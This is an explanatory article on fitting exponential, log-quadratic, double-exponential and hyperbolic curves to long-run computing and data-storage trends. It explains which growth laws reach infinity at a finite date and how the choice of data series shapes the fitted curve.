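# Fitting super-exponential curves to computing and information trends, and when the fit implies a singularity

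## What a super-exponential fit claims

A super-exponential fit is a formula, matched to past data, in which a quantity grows by a larger percentage each year than the year before. Researchers have fitted such formulas to long records of computing speed, computing cost and data storage. Some of these formulas become infinite at a particular date, while others follow the same records about as closely but always stay finite.

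People usually describe these technologies as growing exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. Gordon Moore proposed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Engineers and commentators later applied the term "Moore's law" to almost every measure of computer hardware. But over a century or more of data, the doubling times seem to have shortened. This raises the question of which curve to fit to the data, and how far to trust it beyond the last data point.

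### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

The growth rate, written g, is the proportional increase per year. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten explains it with a bank account. An account that pays 1% a year adds 1% of its balance each year and doubles in about 70 years. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, means growth of about 60% a year.

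The doubling times in these figures equal 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and g is the slope of the natural logarithm of the quantity. This makes g the growth rate at an instant, which is close to the yearly percentage increase when growth is slow but differs from it when growth is fast. For example, an 18-month doubling time means g = 0.46 per year, which compounds continuously to Felten's 60% over twelve months.

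On an ordinary graph, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth are hard to tell apart by eye because both stay near the bottom and then shoot up. A logarithmic plot spaces the vertical axis so that equal distances stand for equal ratios, which makes the step from 1 to 10 as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year therefore traces a straight line. The line bends upward if the growth rate rises and flattens if it falls. Both happen in computing. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows processor clock speeds following a straight line until 2004 and then levelling off, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising. MIRI also complains that popular books use "exponential" for almost anything that improves quickly. In curve fitting, the word means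 only growth at a constant rate.

The table compares two invented quantities, both of which take ten years over their first doubling.

| Size relative to the start | Every doubling takes 10 years | Each doubling takes a fifth less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 18 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 24.4 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 29.5 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 44.6 |
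| about a million | year 200 | year 49.4 |
| about a trillion | year 400 | year 49.99 |

The shrinking doubling times (10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 years and so on) always total less than 50 years, however many are added. The quantity therefore passes every finite size before year 50 and has no finite value at year 50. Shrinking doubling times don't always imply such a date. If they were instead 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 years and so on (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), their total would grow without limit and the quantity would stay finite at every date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines super-exponential growth as growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, so both patterns qualify.

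### Who has fitted such curves, and why

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plots the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic plot, the points curve upward. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so g rose from about 0.23 to 0.35 to 0.69. He concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, which makes the curve a double exponential that stays finite at every date. Taken alone, his three doubling times would fit three straight segments with breaks at 1950 and 1966 equally well. Kurzweil used the curve to argue that people who project today's pace forward badly underestimate progress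 in the coming century.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) at the Santa Fe Institute ran a formal statistical test of the common belief in exponential progress. They took six measures: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and a cost version of each. Five of the six series reach back into the nineteenth century. In a short companion piece, *The singularity as a phase transition*, three of the group explained a further motive for the work (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011). They argued that influential writers had been too quick to dismiss curves that reach an infinite value on the ground that nothing real can be infinite. In their view, such a curve is useful because it shows that the trend must break.

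More recently, the same curves have appeared in forecasts of AI. A common measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. METR fits an exponential to its measurements. Others expect super-exponential growth, and the AI Futures Project writes in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that disagreement over how far the growth departs from an exponential can produce "vastly different predictions". Partly for that reason, the project has since given more weight to other measures.

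### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity can mean a point at which a formula's value becomes infinite. The simplest case is 1/x as x shrinks to zero. If x is the time left until some date T, this gives the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t), where t is the present date. With time measured in years, the curve's value is 1 a year before T and 365 a day before T, and at T the formula divides by zero. This property of the formula is called a finite-time singularity, and T is the formula's singular date.

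The technological singularity has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made the term current with an essay in 1993, and its meaning then spread in several directions. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), counted nine:

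- accelerating change, exponential or faster;
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems design still smarter ones;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
- a prediction horizon, past which nobody can foresee events;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation;
- a complexity disaster, where growing interconnection ends in crisis;
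- an inflexion point, where growth on an S-shaped curve begins to slow;
- infinite progress, where the rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time.

Only infinite progress is itself a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of infinite progress. The rest could happen while every quantity stays finite, although a model of them may contain a singular date.

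Mathematical and technological singularities share a name, but neither implies the other. A curve fitted to the storage density of tapes and disks contains no information about what machines can reason about, so its singular date cannot forecast superhuman AI without a further argument. It bothers Sandberg that people also notice that infinity is unphysical and conclude that they can ignore the technological singularity too. Kurzweil's forecast of a technological singularity never relied on a mathematical one. He calls the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history", yet he holds that growth rates will "remain finite" throughout.

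Felten is sceptical partly because a literal singularity requires a doubling time that falls all the way to zero, which ordinary super-exponential growth does not produce. He is right about that, but he seems to be wrong that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano did not expect the rise to continue indefinitely. He thought the important question was whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before it hit its limits, since most people would call that a singularity whether or not it fit the mathematical definition.

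The most famous singularity date also comes from population data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the number of people on Earth with a hyperbolic curve that goes to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population stopped following the curve in about 1970.

### Fitting a curve, and forecasting with it

Fitting a curve means choosing a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and finding the values that bring it closest to the data. An exponential has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. The general hyperbolic curve, C/(T − t)^p, has three, including the singular date T. Researchers don't observe T but estimate it from the data along with C and p, and the result depends on their having chosen a formula that includes such a date.

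A fit is close when its residuals, the observed values minus the fitted ones, are small. Suppose a quantity measures 1 in year 0, 2 in year 10 and 5 in year 20. The best straight line through the logarithms of these values has a growth rate of 0.080 per year, which is a doubling time of 8.6 years. Its residuals are +0.04, −0.07 and +0.04, so the data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. An exponential fitted to a long series leaves this same pattern when the logarithms of the data bend upward.

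The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes two main ways to turn residuals into a single score. Least squares chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, assuming that the curve plus random scatter produced them. The two methods choose the same curve when the scatter is bell-shaped, equally large everywhere and independent from point to point. Maximum likelihood is useful when those conditions fail, for instance when one unusually good machine is followed by several more, so that neighbouring residuals resemble each other.

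The fit also depends on whether residuals are measured on raw values or on logarithms. A curve that is too high by a factor of two misses by 1 when the true value is 1, and by a million when the true value is a million. Least squares on the raw values would weight the second miss a trillion times more heavily than the first, and would in effect fit only the last few points. Taking logarithms first makes the two misses equal. A comparison between formulas has to use the same scale for both. The LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* reported that a hyperbolic curve with a very near singular date fit METR's data better than an exponential. The writer withdrew the comparison after a reader noticed that the hyperbolic fit used raw values and the exponential fit used logarithms.

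A formula with more parameters can bend in more ways, so it will usually fit the data more closely whether or not it describes anything real. Statisticians therefore use scores such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which starts from the likelihood and adds a penalty for each parameter. Even a penalised score measures only how well a curve describes the past. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) quotes the forecasting statistician as saying, "A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well." He recommends fitting the curve to one part of the record, the training set, and judging it on another part, the test set, not used in the fit. Nagy and colleagues apply the same caution to their own curves, which they call simplified descriptions of past performance.

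A hyperbolic curve passes exactly through the three invented measurements, 1, 2 and 5. So does a log-quadratic curve, exp(a + bt + kt²), whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year and which never becomes infinite. Both curves have three parameters, so a penalty for extra parameters cannot favor either one. In year 30 the hyperbolic curve is at 19 and the log-quadratic curve is at 16, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. By year 40 they are at about 280 and 61. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite halfway through year 46, when the log-quadratic curve is at about 170.

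## Which formulas reach infinity at a date

The hyperbolic and log-quadratic curves through 1, 2 and 5 diverge because the growth rate rises by the same amount each year on the log-quadratic curve and by a larger amount each year on the hyperbolic one. The double exponential lies between them. Its growth rate also rises by more each year, but the curve stays finite at every date. An accelerating growth rate therefore doesn't always produce a singularity, and it takes some arithmetic to determine when it does.

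### Four curves and their growth rates

People often shorten the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t) to "1/t", where t is now the time left until the singular date T. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) reached the same curve but measured time from the singular date, so he wrote computer speed as −1/t, where t is negative until the singularity at t = 0. He remarked that someone might mistake the curve for an exponential around t = −1.

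The logarithm of the general hyperbolic curve, C/(T − t)^p, is log C − p·log(T − t). The slope of this logarithm is the growth rate, g = p/(T − t). The last column of the table gives g′, the rate at which g changes.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate g | g′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(a + bt) | b | 0 |
| Log-quadratic | exp(a + bt + kt²) | b + 2kt | 2k, a constant |
| Double exponential (pure form) | exp(a + b·e^(ct)) | bc·e^(ct) | cg |
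| Hyperbolic | C/(T − t)^p | p/(T − t) | g²/p |

When the growth rate g doubles, its rate of change g′ stays the same on a log-quadratic curve, doubles on a double exponential and quadruples on a hyperbolic curve. On a hyperbolic curve, g = p/(T − t), so the time left until the singular date T is p/g, and 1/g falls linearly to zero at T. If p = 1 and the growth rate is 10% a year, the singular date is ten years away.

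Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses an example to show how much the rule for g′ matters. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. The growth rate is rising by a fixed 0.1 per month, so g = 0.1t with t in months, and the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), which is a log-quadratic curve. After 100 months it would be doubling every two days, but it would still be finite. On a double exponential, growth of 10% and then 20% would be followed by 40%. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate would instead become infinite, because 1/g falls from 10 to 5 in one month and reaches zero a month later.

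Ord's formula treats the percentages as instantaneous growth rates. If the measure instead compounds once a month, by factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on, it reaches about 3 × 10^33 times its starting size after 60 months, compared with about 10^78 times for e^(0.05t²). Neither version reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil's curve for computing speed is a pure double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2% a year. It is 0.17 per year in 1900 and 0.57 in 2000, for doubling times of 4.1 and 1.2 years. If the curve continued to 2100, speed per dollar would then double about every four months.

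In a more general double exponential, the growth rate is a constant plus a term that grows exponentially. Aghion, Jones and Jones derive such a case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, for an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. That steady rate is the constant part of output's growth rate.

Slowing growth fits the same scheme. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, propose studying economies in which the growth rate g declines at a percentage rate proportional to g. This gives g′ = −βg², with β a positive constant, which is the hyperbolic rule with its sign reversed. Its solutions grow like powers of time, such as t².

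### Adding up the doubling times

A curve that keeps doubling has a singular date only if its doubling times have a finite total.

The curve 1/(T − t) doubles whenever the time left halves. Sixteen years before T, the next doubling takes eight years, and later ones take four years, two years, one year, six months and so on. These add up to sixteen years, so infinitely many doublings fit before T. For other values of p, each doubling takes 2^(−1/p) times as long as the one before. In the earlier table of an invented quantity, each doubling time is a fifth shorter than the last, so the quantity follows a hyperbolic curve with p about 3.1 and T at year 50.

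A double exponential never reaches infinity, even though the number of doublings itself grows exponentially. Suppose a quantity has doubled once by year 0, twice by year 10, four times by year 20 and eight times by year 30. The second doubling takes 10 years, the third 5.8, the fourth 4.2 and the fifth 3.2, and the nth takes roughly 14/n years. The total number of doublings doubles each decade, so it is about a thousand by year 100 and about a million by year 200, but it is finite in every year.

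On the log-quadratic curve 2^((t/10)²), the number of doublings grows as the square of time, reaching one by year 10, four by year 20 and nine by year 30. The nth doubling takes about 5/√n years. These times shrink more slowly than 14/n, so their total also grows without limit. A hundred doublings take 100 years and ten thousand take 1,000 years, by which time the quantity is doubling every 18 days.

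So Felten's requirement for a literal singularity, that the doubling time falls to zero, is necessary but not sufficient. The doubling times of the log-quadratic curve and the double exponential both fall to zero, but neither curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the nth doubling time instead shrinks like 1/n², the doubling times add up to about 1.6 times the first, so the curve does reach infinity at a finite date.

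Aghion and colleagues call a growth explosion "Type I" when growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every date, and "Type II" when output becomes infinite in finite time. They read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity around 2045, as predicting a Type I.

A growth rate can also become infinite at a date while the quantity itself stays finite. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) allows for such curves. For example, 10 − √(T − t) equals 9 a year before T and 10 at T, where its slope is infinite. The quantity becomes infinite only if its growth rate is high for long enough before T for it to double infinitely many times.

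### The blow-up condition

Theorists usually start from a growth law and work out the curve from it. If the speed at which a quantity A grows depends only on its present size, the law has the form dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the amount added per year when the size is A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting size A₀ to infinity gives the time needed to get there:

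time to infinity = the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to ∞.

A reaches infinity at that date if the integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. This blow-up condition, called an Osgood-type condition, also requires f(A) to be positive at every size from A₀ upward, since growth would otherwise stall before A reached infinity. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states the condition as an exact equality between the integral and the blow-up date. The test doesn't carry over directly to the equations Ichida studies, in which growth also depends on past sizes.

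If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A takes 0.9 years to grow from 1 to 10, 0.09 years from 10 to 100, and 0.009 years from 100 to 1,000. The times for all further tenfold increases, added to these, bring the total to exactly one year. Under f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, every tenfold increase takes 2.3 years, so the total has no limit.

Growth laws between A and A² are easier to handle after a change of variable. Let u = log A, the natural logarithm, so that du/dt = g = f(A)/A. Since u is also 0.693 times the number of doublings since A was 1, the integral gives the same total as the sum of doubling times. The question is now how fast the growth rate rises as the doublings accumulate:

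- For A^1.001, g = e^(0.001u). The growth rate rises by only 0.07% with each doubling, but it does so at every doubling, so the doubling times shrink in a fixed ratio and their total is finite.
- For A·log A, g = u. The solution is u = e^t, up to a constant, so A is a double exponential and never becomes infinite.
- For A·(log A)², g = u². This is the A² law again, now applied to the logarithm. The logarithm becomes infinite at a date and takes A with it.
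- For A·√(log A), g = √u. The solution is u = (t/2)² if the clock starts from A = 1, so A = e^(t²/4). This is the log-quadratic curve, and it never becomes infinite.

In 1999 Moravec found that a growth law close to A² produces a singularity, which he had not expected, and he judged the laws between A and A² too hard to analyse. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gave exact solutions. For an exponent of 1 + 1/n and a starting size of 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. As n grows, the singular date moves further away and the curve approaches e^t, but the date disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. With an exponent of 1.001 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year, the singular date is 10,000 years away, and the growth rate is only about 11% after the first thousand years.

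Moravec then tried a growth rate of A·(1 + log A) and found exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential with no singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets brought the singularity back. Likewise, multiplying A·log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date, but squaring that last factor gives a singularity. The pattern continues with each further logarithm, so this sequence has no fastest-growing law that avoids a singularity.

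The next table contains ten rows from the appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and an added row for A·√(log A). The curves leave out constants.

| Growth law f(A) | A over time | Infinite at a date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A·√(log A) | e^(t²/4) | No |
| A·log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A·log A·log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| A·log A·(log(log A))² | e^(e^(1/(T − t))) | Yes |
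| A·(log A)² | e^(1/(T − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(T − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(T − t) | Yes |
| A³ | 1/√(T − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(T − t) | Yes |

Curves other than hyperbolas can also reach infinity at a finite date T. A tenth of a year before T, e^(1/(T − t)) is about 22,000, while 1/(T − t) is 10 and −log(T − t) is 2.3. A hundredth of a year before T, they are about 10^43, 100 and 4.6. One second before T, −log(T − t) is still only about 17. The more steeply a curve's growth rate increases with its value, the more of its rise happens just before T, so the curve looks flatter for most of the time before then.

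The curve −log(T − t) is the logarithm of 1/(T − t), and both become infinite at t = T. Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into slower growth, as it turns e^(t²) into t², but it can't remove a singular date.

### The singularity built into the power law

The most common growth law in this field is a power law, dA/dt = kA^r. Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1 and exponential when r is 1. When r is above 1, A follows a hyperbolic curve, proportional to 1/(T − t)^p with p = 1/(r − 1), and reaches infinity at date T. For example, r = 2 gives 1/(T − t) and r = 1.5 gives 1/(T − t)². The time left until T is 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. At 10% a year, that is 10 years if r is 2, 20 years if r is 1.5 and 100 years if r is 1.1.

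No value of r gives a log-quadratic curve or a double exponential. A researcher who adopts the power law and finds faster-than-exponential growth therefore has to conclude that r is above 1, which implies a singular date. The data may support the acceleration, but the singularity comes from the choice of formula. In their carbon dioxide study, Hüsler and Sornette compared only an exponential and a power of (T − t), each with an adjustable baseline. Fitted separately to 1850–1954 and 1959–2009, the exponential did about as well as the power of (T − t), but its growth rate more than doubled between the two periods, from 0.0066 to 0.016 per year. They took this acceleration as most likely a sign of a finite-time singularity, which they interpret as a coming change of regime. A double exponential or a log-quadratic curve would also produce a rise between the two periods, but they tested neither.

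The same restriction can be used to argue for exponential growth. Sandberg recounts that some economic theorists required knowledge to stay finite at every finite date and to approach zero in the infinite past without reaching it at any finite date. Under the power law, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1 and is zero at a finite date if r is below 1, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. But a double exponential with a constant term in its growth rate also meets both requirements, and assuming the power law had excluded it.

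Models with several variables often inherit the restriction. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes a proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that replaces a faulty one in Jones's earlier paper with Aghion. In the model economy, capital and ideas each help to produce the other, and every effect is written as a power. The proof reduces the two equations to one inequality, in which a transformed measure of ideas grows at least as fast as a constant times that measure raised to the power η. It then applies the blow-up integral, which is finite only if η is above 1. This condition means that each round of feedback between capital and ideas amplifies the next. If the feedback exactly sustains itself, growth settles to a constant rate, and if it is any stronger, the economy reaches infinity at a finite date.

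The power law can fairly be defended because it covers slow, exponential and explosive growth with one adjustable number, and because the laws that give super-exponential growth without a singularity occupy a narrow band just above f(A) = A. Economists already call r = 1 a "knife-edge" because an exponent has no particular reason to equal exactly 1. Ord accepts that the band is narrow, though he finds it much wider when feedback comes in discrete steps. He replies that the knife-edge objection depends on assuming the power law and then judging how likely each value of r is. If the form of f is also unknown, A·log A deserves some probability of its own.

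An estimate of r can't settle whether a quantity reaches infinity at a date, because A·log A looks like a power law over any limited range. It rises about as steeply as A^1.14 around A = 1,000 and about as steeply as A^1.07 around A = 1,000,000. A researcher with data from either range could report an exponent above 1 and calculate a singular date for a quantity that has none. Only a long, clean record would reveal the error, by showing the exponent drift towards 1. Even then, the blow-up integral covers every size up to infinity, while the data stop at the largest size observed. Two growth laws can agree perfectly up to that size and differ beyond it, so that only one has a singular date.

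## Choosing what to measure: speed, cost, storage density or total information

A growth law for "computing power" could describe the speed of the best machine, the speed that a dollar buys, or the combined capacity of every machine in the world. The fastest machine often delivers less speed per dollar than a slower one. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, calculated that the top supercomputer of 2006 was about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer on his list. But one of IBM's standard supercomputers cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer.

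The world's total capacity is the number of devices times the performance of each, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, built their estimates this way. In their example, the number of storage devices doubles, each device holds three times as many binary digits, and better compression fits six times as much information into each digit. The total grows 36-fold, although the hardware capacity of each device has only tripled. *How much of the global information and communication explosion* found that between 1986 and 2007 better technology contributed two to six times as much to growth as additional devices did. The number of storage devices seemed to be levelling off at about 20 per person. Once it levels off, the total grows more slowly even if each device keeps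 improving at the same rate.

### The main data sets

In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published the six series that Nagy and colleagues later tested. Bandwidth is in kilobits per second, computing speed is in millions of instructions per second, and the cost versions use 2004 dollars. Magee (2007) described such measures as tracking technical capability, not how widely people use a technology. Koh and Magee thought all six trends were roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues dropped one 2001 machine from the data after Magee confirmed that its entry was wrong.

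Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from arithmetic by hand to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus, 2017) extended the cost series to 2014.

Kurzweil's series, which measures calculations per second per $1,000, is the best known and the hardest to check. MIRI could not find the sources for his 2012 version or tell whether he had adjusted the figures for inflation, so it used Koh and Magee's data instead.

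| Data set | What it measures | Years | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | Best storage density, bandwidth and speed, and each per dollar | Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century | Records only |
| Nordhaus | Computing speed, and its cost in dollars or hours of work | 1850–2006, later extended to 2014 | 253 devices |
| Kurzweil | Calculations per second per $1,000 | 1900–2010 in the 2012 version | 49 devices in the 2001 version |
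| Hilbert and López | World capacity to store, communicate and compute | 1986–2007 | Four years, 60 kinds of technology |

### Whether the world's total has accelerated

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, found that between 1986 and 2007 stored information grew by an average of 23% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28% and general-purpose computing by 58%. A year later they revised the storage figure to 25% and the computing figure to 61%. These averages can't show whether growth sped up during the period. Hilbert and López estimated totals for only four years (1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007) because they lacked reliable data on compression for the years between. They regarded the resulting three growth periods as the minimum for judging the shape of a curve.

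Storage capacity did not accelerate steadily. It was 2.6 exabytes (billion billion bytes) in 1986, 54 in 2000 and 309 in 2007, so its growth rate rose slightly, from 0.22 per year before 2000 to 0.25 after it. Hilbert and López also compare storage capacity with the amount of information communicated each year, which grew by about 7% a year. Capacity equalled 0.6% of that amount in 1986, 3% in 1993, 5% in 2000 and 16% in 2007, which means it grew quickly up to 1993, more slowly up to 2000 and quickly again up to 2007.

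Counting only digital storage makes growth look faster than counting all storage. According to eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes*, digital devices held 25% of the total in 2000 and 94% in 2007, with videocassettes, paper and other analog media holding the rest. Digital storage thus doubled every 1.6 years, while total storage doubled every 2.8 years. Much of the digital growth came from replacing analog media, which has to end when the digital share reaches 100%.

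Hilbert and López put the world's total computing capacity at 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986, 22.5 quadrillion in 1993, 1.8 quintillion in 2000 and 196 quintillion in 2007. Growth accelerated, with a continuous rate of 0.49 per year in the first period, 0.63 in the second and 0.67 in the third. Some of this rise comes from adding together two kinds of computing that grew at different rates. The capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 61% a year, and that of chips built for particular jobs, such as graphics processors, by 86%. Had both rates been constant, the total's growth rate would still have risen from 0.58 to 0.61 as specialised chips made up a larger share.

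A sum of exponentials with different growth rates always bends upward on a logarithmic plot. But its growth rate can't exceed that of its fastest-growing term, so it doesn't become infinite at any finite date. The rest of the acceleration may have a similar cause, because graphics processors overtook microcontrollers among the specialised chips in the 1990s.

### Measured and modelled totals

Nobody has measured the world's stored information directly. Hilbert and López drew on more than 1,100 sources for the number of devices and their capacities. They had no reliable data on how full the world's disks were, so their storage total includes both used and empty space. They estimated that people used only 6–9% of the installed computing capacity of general-purpose computers.

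Hilbert and López also have to model compression, because they express every total as the space the information would need under the best compression of 2007. In their illustrative figures, a megabyte of disk filled with video counts as 0.017 megabytes in 1986, 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007. The measured capacity of the same hardware therefore grows about 60-fold, rising about 19-fold by 1993 and threefold after that.

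Other estimates count different things. The market-research firm IDC estimated the space on all digital storage and memory at 264 exabytes in 2007. IT World Canada reported that Hilbert and López's count of digital hardware for the same year was 363 exabytes. Using IDC's count in one year and Hilbert and López's seven years later would by itself add about 0.045 to a series' yearly growth rate, more than the difference between 0.22 and 0.25. Researchers at Berkeley tried to count only new and unique information, and got 2–3 exabytes for 1999 and 5.4 for 2002.

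IDC's "global datasphere" covers the data that people and machines create, capture or copy in a year, most of which nobody keeps. The figures for past years come from a model, and the widely reproduced charts also include forecasts. A curve fitted to the forecast years would mainly reproduce IDC's assumptions about growth.

### Records and joined technologies

Koh and Magee use record series, which keep only the observations that beat every earlier one. If the best machines found for five successive years have speeds of 10, 40, 20, 30 and 50, the record series is 10, 40 and 50. Nagy and colleagues favour this method because a researcher needs to follow only the best technologies. However, a record series can't fall, so a setback such as the rise in disk prices after the 2011 floods in Thailand would appear only as a gap.

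Records are also sensitive to missing data. Discovering a missing machine can raise a record but never lower it, so records from poorly documented periods are probably too low. As documentation improves, the series gets closer to the true record and seems to grow faster than the technology did.

A series that joins several technologies can bend upward on a logarithmic plot even if none of them accelerates. Suppose one storage medium starts at a density of 100 and doubles every 20 years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The first is denser for about 15 years, and the second is denser from then on. Each follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but the highest available density bends upward where the lines cross. This acceleration is real, since users get faster progress after the crossing, but it would continue only if a third medium improved faster still. Koh and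 Magee's storage series covers punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks, and their computing series runs from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013) describes a "step and wait" model by Ashish Sood and colleagues, in which technologies jump ahead and then pause. Sood's group found that this model described a wide range of technologies better than continuous models such as Moore's law. If they are right, the growth rate over any decade depends partly on how many jumps fall within it.

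### Start dates, prices and precision

Changing the start date can reverse the curvature. Nordhaus estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each period, which equals the growth rate of speed per dollar.

| Period | Growth rate g of speed per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.01 |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 |
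| 1995–2006 | 0.61 |

Growth accelerates sharply in a series that starts in 1850, but it slows down in one that covers only 1945–1985 and in one that starts in 1985. Most of the acceleration comes from two jumps, around 1945 and 1985, which a smooth super-exponential curve spreads over the whole record.

The early data are also the weakest. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine differed by up to a factor of three. Over 40 years, an error of that size changes the estimated growth rate by 0.03, which is about as large as the rate Nordhaus found for computing speed and cost before the 1940s but too small to produce the jump to 0.45. The data therefore support a sharp change in the 1940s but are too uncertain to show much about the shape of the curve before then.

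Measuring the cost of computing relative to wages instead of other prices makes the most difference in the slow early years. Between 1900–1939 and the 1940s, the cost fell by 5.3% a year relative to other prices and by 9.6% a year relative to wages. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, it fell by 74% a year on both measures, so the wage-based series accelerates less. Using the price of a whole computer instead of the price of computing makes a difference at every date, because a computer's price includes parts that do no computing. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by 23% a year relative to prices in general, less than half as fast as Nordhaus's price of computing.

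Researchers must also decide what counts as a computation. An adding machine can't run a modern benchmark, so Nordhaus used addition speed for the earliest devices, a formula based on memory and calculation time for mid-century ones, and sets of test programs for recent ones. To check that errors had not built up across these measures, he compared a 1.7 GHz Dell directly with a human at simple sums. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast in this test and 410 billion times as fast in his index, which is very close over such a range. Over short periods the benchmarks agree less well. On the same 30 machines, tested over 11 months, scores improved by 38% a year on one benchmark and 24% on another.

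The precision of the numbers also affects measured speed. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so a chip can do many more of the smaller multiplications per second. Nordhaus kept the length of the numbers constant when he compared addition speeds, and Moravec assumed a standard 32 bits in his measure of computing power. A series that moves gradually from 64-bit to 8-bit operations will show extra growth until the move is complete.

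### What a change of scale alters

Plotting a quantity on a logarithmic axis doesn't change its growth rate, but replacing the quantity with its logarithm does. For example, a memory of n bits can be in 2^n states. If its capacity in bits doubles every two years, the number of states grows as a double exponential. Both descriptions are correct, but only the number of states grows super-exponentially.

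Chess ratings have the same ambiguity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where being twice as strong as an opponent means having two-to-one odds of winning. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their strength has risen roughly exponentially.

| Quantity | Its logarithm | The logarithm of that |
|---|---|---|
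| e^(t²) | t², slower than exponential | 2·log t |
| e^(e^t) | e^t, exponential | t, a straight line |
| 1/(T − t) | −log(T − t), infinite at T | log(−log(T − t)), infinite at T |

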